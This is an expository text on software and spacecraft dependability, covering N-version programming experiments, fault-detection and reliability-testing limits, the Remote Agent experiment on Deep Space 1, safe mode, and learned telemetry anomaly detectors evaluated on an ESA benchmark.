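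Some versions failed together because their programmers had made the same mistake. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. But versions also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests that some inputs are harder than others, which could make programs fail together even without a shared mistake. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs, and if failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million. But both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so double failures happen once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times as often as independence predicts.

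The result started a long argument. Among the critics were Algirdas Avižienis and several of his former students. Avižienis was lead author of the taxonomy of faults and failures and an early advocate of N-version programming. The group objected that the experiment had not required a proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Their own study of six flight-control programs had found few identical faults.

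Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together, and that the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed many of the algorithms. The evidence favours them on the main point. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson's claim concerned only one small problem, though, and most of their programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees.

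Diverse software is easier to justify for detecting faults than for keeping a system running after them. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long. Swedish railways used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right. Cost used to be the main obstacle to writing more versions, but language models have made them cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again. Programs written by one model are unlikely to fail more independently than programs written by 27 people.

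### How engineers look for software faults

A range check tests whether a value lies within set limits before the program uses it. An assertion does the same for any condition the programmer believes must hold at that point. On Ariane 5, a range check could have capped the velocity number at 32,767, and the rocket would probably have flown on, since nothing in flight needed the result. The processor did detect the overflow, but the specified response destroyed the rocket, so designers also have to plan what a check should do when the fault is in the software rather than the hardware. Range checks miss wrong but plausible values, such as a gyroscope reading that is 0.1 degrees per second too high.

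Requirements tracing links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. It exposes unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for. Ariane 5's alignment code would have passed because it traced to a requirement left over from Ariane 4. Tracing also could not have revealed that the trajectory was missing from the requirements, because there was no entry to trace.

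Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Take a program that sounds a warning if an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once, and a single test with a low aircraft and the gear up achieves that. Decision coverage also requires a test in which the warning stays silent, for instance with a high aircraft and the gear up. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. That adds a low aircraft with the gear down. A program that always reads the gear as up would pass the first two tests and fail this one. The aviation software standard DO-178C asks for the strictest criterion where a failure would be catastrophic. (Neural networks have few such branches, so they need other measures.)

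Even when tests have run every part of the code, it can still give wrong answers for some values. In one of Knight and Leveson's programs, a programmer had used the wrong index, and the program failed on 1,297 of the million cases. A program with that failure rate has a 77 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. Coverage also can't reveal missing code, such as code to handle the forgotten 180-degree case.

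In static analysis, a tool examines the code without running it. One kind calculates the range of values each variable can take. If an input lies between 0 and 100 and the program doubles it, the result lies between 0 and 200. The tool tracks these ranges along every path through the program, and can show that no conversion will overflow for any permitted input. It overestimates the ranges to keep the calculation manageable, which leads to false alarms. The result also depends on the input ranges that engineers supply. A sufficiently precise tool would have passed the Ariane conversion as safe if given Ariane 4 velocities, but flagged it if given Ariane 5 velocities. Engineers now also use language models to look for bugs, but the models don't guarantee that code is free of overflows for every permitted input.

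Formal proof goes further and shows mathematically that a program meets a precise specification for every input. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini identified two weaknesses: a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings that may be inaccurate. Proof-checking software has greatly reduced the first problem. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

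All of these methods can leave a wrong requirement in place. A flawless proof that Ariane's inertial unit met its specification would have confirmed that it shut down after any exception. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, explains that what software is intended to do has to remain partly informal, so there is no complete document to check the requirements against. Wrong requirements are found mainly when people who know the vehicle question them or when a realistic test produces an unwanted result. The Ariane board recommended reviewers from outside the project and simulations with as much real equipment as possible.

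### The limit of testing

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by testing alone that its flight-control software causes a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of getting through t hours without one is e^(−λt). To have 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that software with a rate of λ would pass only 5 percent of the time:

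e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

If λ is one in a billion, t is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would need about 170 years. Those hours must also be free of failures, and strictly the count restarts after every change to the software.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two possible ways around this. One is to track how a program's failure rate falls as bugs are removed, and extrapolate. They fitted such a trend to published data on a program that ran ten times a second. Engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take an average of 340,000 years to appear, even if the trend held that far.

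The other possibility is to combine several less reliable versions. If each of three versions runs once a second and fails once in a million runs, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently. If they don't, it could fail as often as about once in a hundred hours. Testing can easily miss this dependence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and pairs fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence predicts. A hundred years of testing would probably not show a single joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can disprove independence in unreliable software but can never establish it at the levels of reliability that aircraft need.

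Some systems avoid the limit because they act only on demand. A reactor's emergency shutdown software may act once a year or less, and a simulator can present thousands of emergencies in a day. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the software fails on no more than one demand in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. But Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster testing introduces a different doubt, because the simulator may present unrealistic demands or the program that judges the answers may be wrong.

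### Prior evidence and architecture

Engineers seldom know nothing about a program before testing it, so one reply is that the calculation ignores most of the evidence. A team may have built similar systems for decades, followed a strict process and proved parts of the code. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper takes this seriously by using Bayesian statistics, in which test results update an earlier degree of belief. For an observer with no earlier belief, the probability that software which has run for T hours without failure will run for another t is

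T ÷ (T + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. Someone who concludes from such a test that the software will probably last a million hours must have more or less believed it beforehand. A development method's good record doesn't justify a belief that strong. If the method has succeeded in all of ten projects, the same reasoning gives it eleven chances in twelve of succeeding in the next. Combining the record with the test raises confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the combined evidence still fell far short of justifying that belief.

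Expert judgement has a similar problem. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) address it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* by working out the highest probability of failure consistent with an expert's judgement. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. If nothing is known about the remaining 1 percent, the cautious assumption is that the system always fails in that case, which makes the overall probability of failure about 1 in 100. The expert's doubt contributes far more to that figure than the claimed failure rate does.

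For software, aviation regulators rely on development assurance instead of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to demanding a very low failure probability and then certifying by a method that can't show the software achieves it. Some experts argued from the same mathematics that regulators were right not to ask for a number nobody can demonstrate. The good safety record of airliners accumulated after certification, so it is weaker evidence about a new design.

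A more promising approach is to design the system so that it depends less on one complex program. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add a separate means of protection. Littlewood and Strigini recommended keeping the safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. By 2011 they were also interested in pairing a complex channel with one simple enough that it might contain no faults.

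The advantage of such a pair is that engineers need not assume that the two programs fail independently. The system fails only if both channels fail, and the simple channel can fail only if it contains a fault. If tests show that the complex channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is one chance in a hundred that the simple one has any fault, the chance of losing both is at most about one in a million. This multiplication still assumes that the doubt about the simple channel is separate from the evidence about the complex one, though that is a weaker assumption than independent failure. The one chance in a hundred also has to cover wrong requirements as well as coding mistakes. If the designers of both channels worked from the same mistaken trajectory, the simple channel could implement its specification perfectly and still fail at the same moment as the complex one.

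## How a spacecraft diagnoses itself and retreats to safe mode

A distant spacecraft may have to deal with a fault hours or days before anyone on the ground learns of it. Its software therefore runs checks, from limits on single readings to comparisons with a model of the vehicle. If the software cannot repair a fault, the spacecraft retreats to safe mode and waits for help from the ground.

### Limits and cross-checks

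The simplest test is a range check, which compares a single reading with set limits. It takes almost no computing power and catches gross faults, such as a broken wire that sends a temperature reading to the bottom of its scale. But the right limit often depends on what the spacecraft is doing. Zero current from a solar panel is normal in the Earth's shadow but suggests a fault in sunlight. Engineers therefore have to attach conditions to many limits, and they can get the conditions wrong as well as the limits.

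Comparing two sensors catches some of the wrong but plausible values that a range check misses. If a satellite turns at up to 1 degree per second, the range check on each gyroscope needs a limit above 1. But two gyroscopes that measure the same rotation should differ only by noise, however fast the satellite turns. If the noise in each has a standard deviation (its typical size) of 0.02 degrees per second, noise alone will almost never push the difference past a limit of 0.15.

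### The Kalman filter test

Software can also compare a sensor's reading with a prediction. Many spacecraft do this with a Kalman filter, a calculation that keeps an estimate of the vehicle's orientation and turning rate, and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. In each cycle, the filter uses the laws of motion and the latest commands to predict each sensor's next reading. The actual reading minus the prediction is the residual, r. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, and further when the prediction is more uncertain relative to the sensor.

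A residual is suspicious only if it is large compared with its normal size. The filter calculates that size as the covariance S, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the sensor. For one sensor, S is the square of the residual's standard deviation. For several, it is a table that also records how strongly the residuals tend to move together. The filter raises an alarm when

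rᵀ S⁻¹ r > threshold

With one sensor, the left side is r²/S, the square of the number of standard deviations by which the reading is off. With several unrelated residuals, it is the sum of those squares. If the noise follows a bell curve and the model is right, this value has a chi-square distribution, so engineers can calculate the threshold from the false-alarm rate they will accept. For a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per check, the threshold is about 24 for one sensor and 28 for two.

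S⁻¹ matters when residuals are correlated. If the filter compares two sensors with the same prediction, both residuals contain that prediction's error and tend to move together. Suppose their correlation is 0.9. If both readings are two standard deviations above the prediction, the formula gives an unremarkable 4.2. If one is two standard deviations above and the other two below, it gives 80, although neither reading would have tripped a limit by itself.

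Suppose a fault adds a constant 0.05 degrees per second to a gyroscope with noise of 0.02, and that the prediction adds little error. A typical reading is then off by 2.5 standard deviations, whose square is 6.25, far below the threshold of 24. Lowering the threshold to 6.25 would catch about half of the faulty readings. But a healthy gyroscope's readings would exceed it 1.2 percent of the time, or about 1,000 times a day at one reading per second.

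The mean of 25 readings is a much better test. Averaging divides the noise by the square root of 25, to 0.004, and leaves the 0.05 unchanged. The mean is therefore 12.5 standard deviations off, and the formula gives 156. But collecting the readings takes 25 seconds, during which the error in the estimated orientation can grow to 1.25 degrees. Averaging also helps less if successive errors are related, as they may be while a gyroscope warms up.

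A Kalman filter can hide a fault as well as reveal it. Every gyroscope has a constant error, which many filters estimate and subtract. If a fault grows slowly, the filter keeps correcting for it and the residual stays small. Engineers can guard against this by putting a simple limit on the estimated error.

### Finding the faulty part

The pattern of residuals can show which part is at fault. Take a satellite with a gyroscope, a Sun sensor, a magnetometer and a reaction wheel. Its software can compare the three sensors in pairs, and it can compare the gyroscope with the rotation that the wheel commands should have caused. Each fault makes a different set of residuals large:

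| Faulty part | Gyroscope and Sun sensor | Gyroscope and magnetometer | Sun sensor and magnetometer | Gyroscope and wheel command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope | large | large | small | large |
| Sun sensor | large | small | large | small |
| Magnetometer | small | large | large | small |
| Reaction wheel | small | small | small | large |

The software can look up which part has failed from the pattern of residuals, but it should not do so too early. A small gyroscope fault may push the last residual over its threshold before the first two, and until those two also cross theirs, the pattern matches a broken wheel.

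Double faults are harder to diagnose. If the gyroscope and the wheel both fail, the pattern is the same as when only the gyroscope fails, so the software would switch to a spare gyroscope and find the last residual still large. A table that covered every combination would soon become unmanageable, because with 50 parts that can each fail in one way, there are 1,225 possible pairs of faults and 19,600 sets of three.

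### Diagnosis from a model

Livingstone, a program developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, diagnosed faults using a model of the spacecraft, so it needed no such table. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains the method. Engineers listed the modes each component could be in, wrote rules for its behaviour in each mode, and specified how the components were connected. A valve, for example, could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and nothing flowed through it when it was closed or stuck closed. The rules were deliberately coarse, and separate programs sorted sensor readings into ranges such as high, low and nominal.

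Livingstone then searched for a combination of modes, one per component, consistent with the commands sent and the readings received. It tried the most likely combinations first and used each contradiction to rule out others.

Suppose the computer commands a camera's power switch to turn off, but the switch's sensor still reads "on" and current still flows. These readings contradict the assumption that every part is working. A stuck switch would explain both readings, and so would two faulty sensors, one on the switch and one measuring the current. But if each fault independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance, two faulty sensors are a thousand times less likely than a stuck switch, so the program diagnoses a stuck switch. If the current had stopped, a single faulty sensor on the switch would have explained the readings.

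Nearly every component also had an "unknown" mode, which was consistent with any behaviour. This let Livingstone diagnose a part failure that nobody had described. It could provide little guidance on repairing such a part, because the unknown mode had no rules.

Livingstone used the same model to choose a recovery. It searched for the least demanding commands, such as repeating an earlier command or resetting a device, that would restore what the spacecraft needed. Recoveries can have side effects. On the spacecraft where Livingstone first flew, one electronics board controlled both the motors that pointed the engine and those that turned the solar panels, so resetting it to fix the engine also meant temporarily losing control of the panels. The onboard software therefore had to check whether a repair would interfere with anything else the spacecraft was doing.

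### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Livingstone flew in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe that tested an ion engine and other new technology. Livingstone was part of a program called Remote Agent. A planner turned goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and Livingstone tracked the state of the hardware. NASA described Remote Agent as artificial intelligence, but engineers wrote its models by hand and it did not learn from data.

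The team could not count on a real fault occurring during the experiment, so it fed the software false readings. According to SpaceDaily, it simulated four failures. One was a camera switch stuck on. Remote Agent tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, concluded that it could not, and made a new plan that left it on. Another was a communication failure on the data bus. Livingstone traced it to a unit that connects a device to the bus, and a reset fixed it. The third was a thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone used the direction of the spacecraft's drift to narrow the fault to two valves. It could not tell which one was stuck, but switching to a different control mode solved the problem in either case. The fourth was a failed sensor.

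The experiment began on 17 May. Remote Agent dealt with the camera switch and started the ion engine, but by about seven the next morning it had failed to order the engine to stop (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). Two parallel parts of the executive were in a deadlock, each waiting for a signal from the other.

The underlying mistake was a timing error. One part of a program checks whether anything has changed and, if nothing has, goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If a change comes between the check and the sleep, the signal arrives too early and has no effect. The team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this happen.

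Another NASA group had found the same mistake two years earlier, in a different part of the executive. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used a model checker, a tool that works through every order in which parallel tasks can run. They first reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks. A typical run of the tool then took at most 20 seconds. Their 1997 work did not cover the code that failed in flight, but after the flight they isolated a suspicious section, modelled it and found the fault there too. This is good evidence that a model checker can find mistakes that depend on rare timing, even when hundreds of hours of testing have missed them.

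*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, a press release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, credited Remote Agent with listing possible reasons for the bug. The team's own reports describe a larger role for the engineers, who collected information using simple commands that the executive still accepted and found the cause by late afternoon. Livingstone had models of switches, valves and thrusters but not of the executive's code, so it could not have diagnosed the deadlock by the method it used for hardware.

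The team wrote a fix, but the project did not install it because there was too little time to test it. The project ran Remote Agent unchanged for six more hours that Friday, judging that the deadlock was unlikely to recur in so short a time. During that run, a reading from the ion engine never reached Remote Agent, so its estimate of the engine's state was wrong, but this did no harm. The team had known that lost messages were a weakness, and resending the readings regularly would have prevented the error.

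By the end, Remote Agent had met all of its agreed objectives. This showed that the method could work on a real spacecraft, though only with faults the team had chosen. The team had also limited the effects of a mistake by ensuring that a single command from the ground or from the ordinary fault-protection software could shut Remote Agent down, much as a runtime monitor can switch off a learned controller.

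NASA later tried a more powerful version of Livingstone on simulated faults aboard its Earth Observing-1 satellite, Space.com reported in *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*. Stottler Henke's more recent program, *Dis-MAESTRO*, also compares a system with a model of that system. It went to the International Space Station in February 2022, and Stottler Henke says it detected and diagnosed faults in a small satellite's power system during an 18-month experiment there.

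### Entering safe mode

Most spacecraft respond to a serious fault more simply, by entering safe mode. In this mode, a spacecraft keeps non-essential equipment off and holds an orientation that gives it enough power, keeps its temperature stable and lets it receive commands, according to *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019).

When a spacecraft enters safe mode, its software typically first cancels the stored sequence of commands, so that no engine burn or camera turn begins during the emergency. It turns off the instruments, stops any tumbling, finds the Sun with simple sensors and points the solar panels at it. It then switches to a wide-beam antenna, which carries data slowly but does not need accurate pointing, and waits. The software can do all this without diagnosing the fault, as long as it establishes that something is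 wrong and that the few parts safe mode depends on still work.

Those parts can fail, and the safe orientation can be wrong. In November 2006 Mars Global Surveyor entered safe mode in an orientation that let the Sun overheat its batteries, and NASA lost the spacecraft.

Spacecraft often enter safe mode. Pujari and colleagues used a database of 240 safe mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, whose causes included hardware, software, the space environment and mistakes in operations. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a blog post about the study behind that database, estimates that a spacecraft has a 60 percent chance of entering safe mode within 200 days.

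### Command-loss timers and recovery

A spacecraft cannot detect some faults directly. If no commands arrive for a week, the receiver may have failed, or the operators may have had nothing to send. To handle this, the spacecraft runs a command-loss timer that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the software treats the receiver as faulty and switches to a spare receiver or another antenna, enters safe mode, or does both. The timer resembles a watchdog timer, but it checks the link to the ground rather than whether a program is still running.

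The timer has to run for longer than the longest planned silence. If operators send a command every seven days, a ten-day timer lets them postpone one session by up to three days. But if the receiver fails just after a session, the spacecraft will not respond for ten days. With a shorter timer it would respond sooner, but a missed session might make it switch from a working receiver to a spare that has not run for years.

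Once operators discover that a spacecraft is in safe mode, they download its records of the fault, look for the cause and decide what to change. Then they turn the equipment back on in stages and resume the mission. Much of the delay may come before this work starts. If operators contact the spacecraft once a week, they learn of a problem an average of three and a half days after it occurs.

Deep Space 1 entered safe mode on 6 May 1999, eleven days before the Remote Agent experiment, because of a problem unrelated to the experiment. Recovery took about a week and delayed the experiment. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter spent more than three months in safe mode in 2009. Such interruptions matter most for spacecraft with ion engines, which produce so little thrust that they may have to run for weeks or months at a time. A spacecraft that stops thrusting for a week may need a new trajectory.

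A spacecraft can also survive but fail in its task. Foust (2026), in *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure*, describes Link, a commercial spacecraft launched in July 2026 to keep NASA's Swift telescope from falling into the atmosphere by raising its orbit. Link lost two of its three reaction wheels. Engineers stabilised it with its thrusters, but NASA and the company concluded that it could no longer attach itself to the telescope and gave up the attempt in August.

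### When retreating is dangerous

Safe mode is dangerous during a landing or an orbit insertion because the spacecraft cannot pause either while engineers investigate. An insertion burn may also require the spacecraft to point its solar panels away from the Sun, so turning to the safe orientation would end the burn.

In December 1998 NASA's NEAR probe was about to enter orbit around the asteroid Eros. Its software had an acceleration limit to protect it from a faulty engine, but engineers had set the limit too low. The normal jolt of the engine starting exceeded it, and the software stopped the burn. The spacecraft entered safe mode, tumbled and nearly ran out of power. Controllers regained contact, but the probe had missed its chance to enter orbit and didn't do so until more than a year later.

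For such manoeuvres, designers can disable the retreat to safe mode or restrict it to a few conditions. They may also keep a spare computer running to continue the burn if the first one fails. When the Cassini probe entered orbit around Saturn in 2004, its burn lasted about an hour and a half and its radio signals took more than 80 minutes to reach Earth, so nobody could have helped in time. According to Bernard and colleagues, engineers designed this manoeuvre to continue through many faults without entering safe mode. They explain that missions usually do this only for critical sequences because the analysis and the software are expensive. It is also risky, because a spacecraft that continues a burn despite alarms will do so even when some of them are real.

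New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, because of a timing problem in a sequence of commands. It lost some data but was ready for the flyby. If it had entered safe mode on the day of the flyby, it could have missed most of the observations it had travelled nine years to make.

### Faults that nobody foresaw

All of these methods depend on what engineers think of in advance. Engineers decide which readings to compare, where to set each threshold and which failures to model. They usually start from a failure modes and effects analysis, such as the spreadsheet of possible failures that the Parker team kept. Jones and colleagues write that the probe's fault management relied heavily on it.

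Experts can get the limits wrong even on a system they know well. The Remote Agent team tested its planner assuming that the spacecraft would never take more than 20 minutes to turn. But some turns could take over an hour, and on those turns the planner struggled to find a plan in the time allowed. The team discovered this only in the last months before the flight, outside its formal tests.

The way projects are organised adds to the difficulty. NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) warned that projects often treated fault management as a loosely defined extra duty for engineers responsible for other parts of the spacecraft. In August 2026, NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* reported that designers often add fault management only after designing the system for normal operation, and that the specialists in each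 may keep separate models that disagree.

The 2026 account describes an attempt to fix this for HelioSwarm, a planned NASA mission in which one hub spacecraft and eight small satellites will measure turbulence in the solar wind. A team led by the company Qualtech Systems built a model of the design, covering power, propulsion, attitude control, communications and other subsystems. The team's software turned the design model into a model of how the spacecraft could fail, then used that to generate the failure list and a set of fault trees. A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it, which is the reverse of how the list works.

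The software also recommended where to put sensors. If two faults produce the same pattern of readings, no program can distinguish them, but another sensor in the right place can make the readings differ. Adding that sensor is far easier while the spacecraft is still being designed. When the design changes, an analysis generated from it is also easier to update than one maintained separately by hand.

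The method has not yet been tested in flight on HelioSwarm. The demonstration used early design information, and SFL Missions (2026) announced its contract to develop the eight small satellites only in March. The method can trace the consequences of any failure in the model, including combinations that an engineer might overlook. Because it cannot trace failures that the model omits, engineers have also turned to learned anomaly detectors.

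## Machine learning that watches telemetry for faults

A learned anomaly detector needs no list of possible faults, because it learns from past telemetry what normal operation looks like. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) reports that control centres have automatic alarms for readings that leave their limits or match a known fault, but that engineers usually find subtler anomalies by looking through the data themselves. A learned detector could help with this search. A satellite can have thousands of telemetry channels, each recording one quantity, such as a temperature or a wheel speed.

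### How an autoencoder detects an anomaly

The autoencoder, a common kind of detector, is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. The first half turns the input into a short code, and the second half rebuilds the input from it. Training adjusts the weights until the rebuilt version of normal telemetry is close to the original. Because the code is short, the network can't copy every reading separately and has to rely on regularities in the data, such as a reaction wheel drawing more current when it turns faster. When new data break such a regularity, the network rebuilds them badly.

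For example, suppose a wheel's speed and its motor current, each measured in standard deviations from its average, are always equal in normal operation. An autoencoder could use the average of the two readings as its code and output that number twice. If both readings are 1, the code is 1 and the reconstruction is exact. If a worn bearing raises the current to 2 while the speed stays at 1, the code and both outputs are 1.5. Each output is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. A range check with limits at 3 standard deviations would miss this fault. A residual test of the kind a Kalman filter uses could catch it, but an engineer would first have to write down how current depends on speed.

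In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) applied an autoencoder to telemetry from a European Space Agency (ESA) mission. Each month they trained it on the previous month's data, after removing extreme values, because a network that trains on faults may learn to reproduce them. The network took in 64 successive readings from each channel, or 32 minutes of data, and compressed them into 16 numbers. The anomaly score was the mean squared error of the reconstruction.

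The next step is to set a threshold for the score. The team started from the level u that only the highest 2 percent of scores exceeded. They then fitted a curve to those scores and used it to estimate the level that 1 percent would exceed. If the scores above u tail off exponentially, and exceed it by σ on average, the threshold is

T = u + σ · ln(0.02 ÷ 0.01) ≈ u + 0.69σ

With u at 0.10 and σ at 0.02, T is about 0.114. The team limited changes in the threshold to 5 percent a month so that one unusual month could not shift it far.

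Finally, the detector merges alarms less than six hours apart into a single event, because flagging 1 percent of scores, with a score every 30 seconds, would produce about 29 alarms a day. This works only if the alarms come in clusters. If 29 alarms were spread evenly over the day, they would be about 50 minutes apart and would merge into one event that never ended.

Monthly retraining lets the detector adapt to normal ageing and changes in how operators use the spacecraft. But a fault that grows over many months also enters the training data, so the detector may come to treat it as normal.

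Other detectors forecast the next readings instead of rebuilding the current ones. The best known is Telemanom, which Hundman and colleagues at NASA published in 2018. It predicted the next 10 readings in a channel from the previous 250, using a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. It compared the prediction errors with a threshold that adapted to recent data. The team also released labelled telemetry from two NASA missions, which became a standard test for later detectors. Kotowski and colleagues consider results on this telemetry unreliable because several studies have since found flaws in the data.

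### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector tests 100 channels once a minute, and each test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. That makes 144,000 tests and an average of 1.44 false alarms a day, or about 526 a year. The two ESA missions that Kotowski and colleagues studied each had between eight and nine real anomalies a year. If the detector catches nine in a year, it raises about 535 alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of them are real.

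Catching more anomalies would barely change that percentage, because there are so few to catch. For half of the alarms to be real, the chance of a false alarm per test would have to fall to about 1 in 6 million. Watching 10 channels instead of 100 would reduce the same detector's false alarms to 53 a year, and if it still caught nine anomalies, 15 percent of its alarms would be real. A detector can therefore look good in a trial on a few channels but raise too many false alarms to be useful on a whole spacecraft.

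Operators have to investigate each alarm, so they stop using a system that wastes their time with false ones. NASA's Telemanom team named false alarms as the main obstacle to wider use of such detectors.

### The European Space Agency benchmark

ESA's operations centre worked with Airbus and the Polish company KP Labs to build a more realistic test. Spacecraft engineers and machine learning specialists labelled telemetry from real missions, and went back over it several times to look for events that they had missed. They hid the missions' names and the meaning of each channel. The benchmark uses two missions:

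| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Channels | 76 | 100 |
| Channels monitored for anomalies | 58 | 47 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare normal events | 78 | 613 |

Rare normal events are unusual but expected, such as manoeuvres, calibrations and resets that operators have commanded. A reset that nobody commanded is an anomaly, even if it looks the same in the telemetry. On Mission 2, a detector that found every unusual event and raised no other alarms would report 644 events, only 5 percent of them anomalies. To do better, it would have to use the commands sent to the spacecraft, which the dataset includes, or remember earlier events of the same kind. None of the detectors that Kotowski and colleagues tested could explicitly distinguish rare normal events from anomalies, so the study's main scores count both as correct finds.

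The main score combines precision P, the share of alarms that match a labelled event, with recall R, the share of events that the detector finds:

F0.5 = 1.25 · P · R ÷ (0.25 · P + R)

The F0.5 score gives more weight to precision than to recall, because operators care most about avoiding false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1. A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.78, while one with the two values swapped scores only 0.55.

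By itself, this formula gives perfect precision and recall to a detector that is always in alarm, because its one long alarm overlaps every event. The benchmark therefore multiplies precision by the true-negative rate, which is the share of normal time when the detector is not in alarm. A detector that is always in alarm has a true-negative rate of zero, so its score is also zero.

### What the first results showed

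Kotowski and colleagues trained each detector on the first half of a mission and tested it on the second. The best scores on all channels were 0.061 for Mission 1 and 0.241 for Mission 2. The best scores on small groups of channels were 0.786 for 6 channels from Mission 1 and 0.949 for 11 channels from Mission 2.

The two higher scores came from methods that don't learn from labelled examples of anomalies, although Alcarria and colleagues describe them as supervised. The 0.786 came from a modified Telemanom that learned only from normal telemetry. The 0.949 came from an isolation forest, which needs no labelled examples. It splits the data at random and flags points that become separated from the rest after only a few splits.

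Simple methods did surprisingly well. The 0.241 score came from a rule that flags any reading more than five standard deviations from its channel's average. The only autoencoder in the benchmark never scored above 0.079 on either mission, mainly because noise and changes in sampling rate caused very many false alarms.

The threshold affected Telemanom's score at least as much as the network did. On the six Mission 1 channels, Telemanom at first scored 0.178. The team then inspected the training data to choose a minimum error size, and ignored prediction errors below it. Precision rose from 0.148 to 0.999 and recall fell from 0.894 to 0.424, which raised the score to 0.786. The team warns that this minimum may not suit other missions.

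This version of Telemanom scored even higher, at 0.968, when the team counted only real anomalies. But its timing was poor. About 86 percent of its correct alarms began before the anomaly did, partly because it smooths its errors over time. Operators told the team that they may dismiss an early alarm as false if they can't soon see anything wrong.

The 0.949 on Mission 2 is less impressive than it looks, because most events in those 11 channels were rare but normal, with large, sudden jumps that are easy to find. The test half of Mission 2 contained nine real anomalies, and no detector identified them accurately.

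### Later results

The monthly retraining method of Alcarria and colleagues scored 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2, using all channels and no labels. They used the autoencoder only for Mission 1. For Mission 2, they grouped normal telemetry into clusters and flagged points that were far from the clusters or in sparsely filled regions.

These scores are far above the benchmark's all-channel results, but the detector still had weaknesses. Recall on Mission 1 was 0.408, so it missed about six events in ten. On Mission 2, the true-negative rate was 0.801, so it was in alarm for about a fifth of all normal time, or about 73 days a year. Merging alarms up to six hours apart may have contributed, if the merged alarms also covered the quiet hours between them. The team also chose the type of model for each mission after studying statistics from the whole mission, including months that a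 real operator would not yet have seen. They suggest that operators could start with a generic detector and choose a model type once they have collected some data, but they did not test this.

Supervised learning is possible on the ESA data because the labels are public. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) trained a graph attention network, which links channels that tend to vary together and learns how much weight to give each link. It scored 0.781 on all Mission 1 channels but only 0.055 on the six-channel group, where its recall was about 1 percent. The team suggests that the network works better when there are many relationships among channels, and there are few among six. That explanation doesn't fit Mission 2, where the same kind of network scored 0.547 on 11 channels and 0.172 on all of them.

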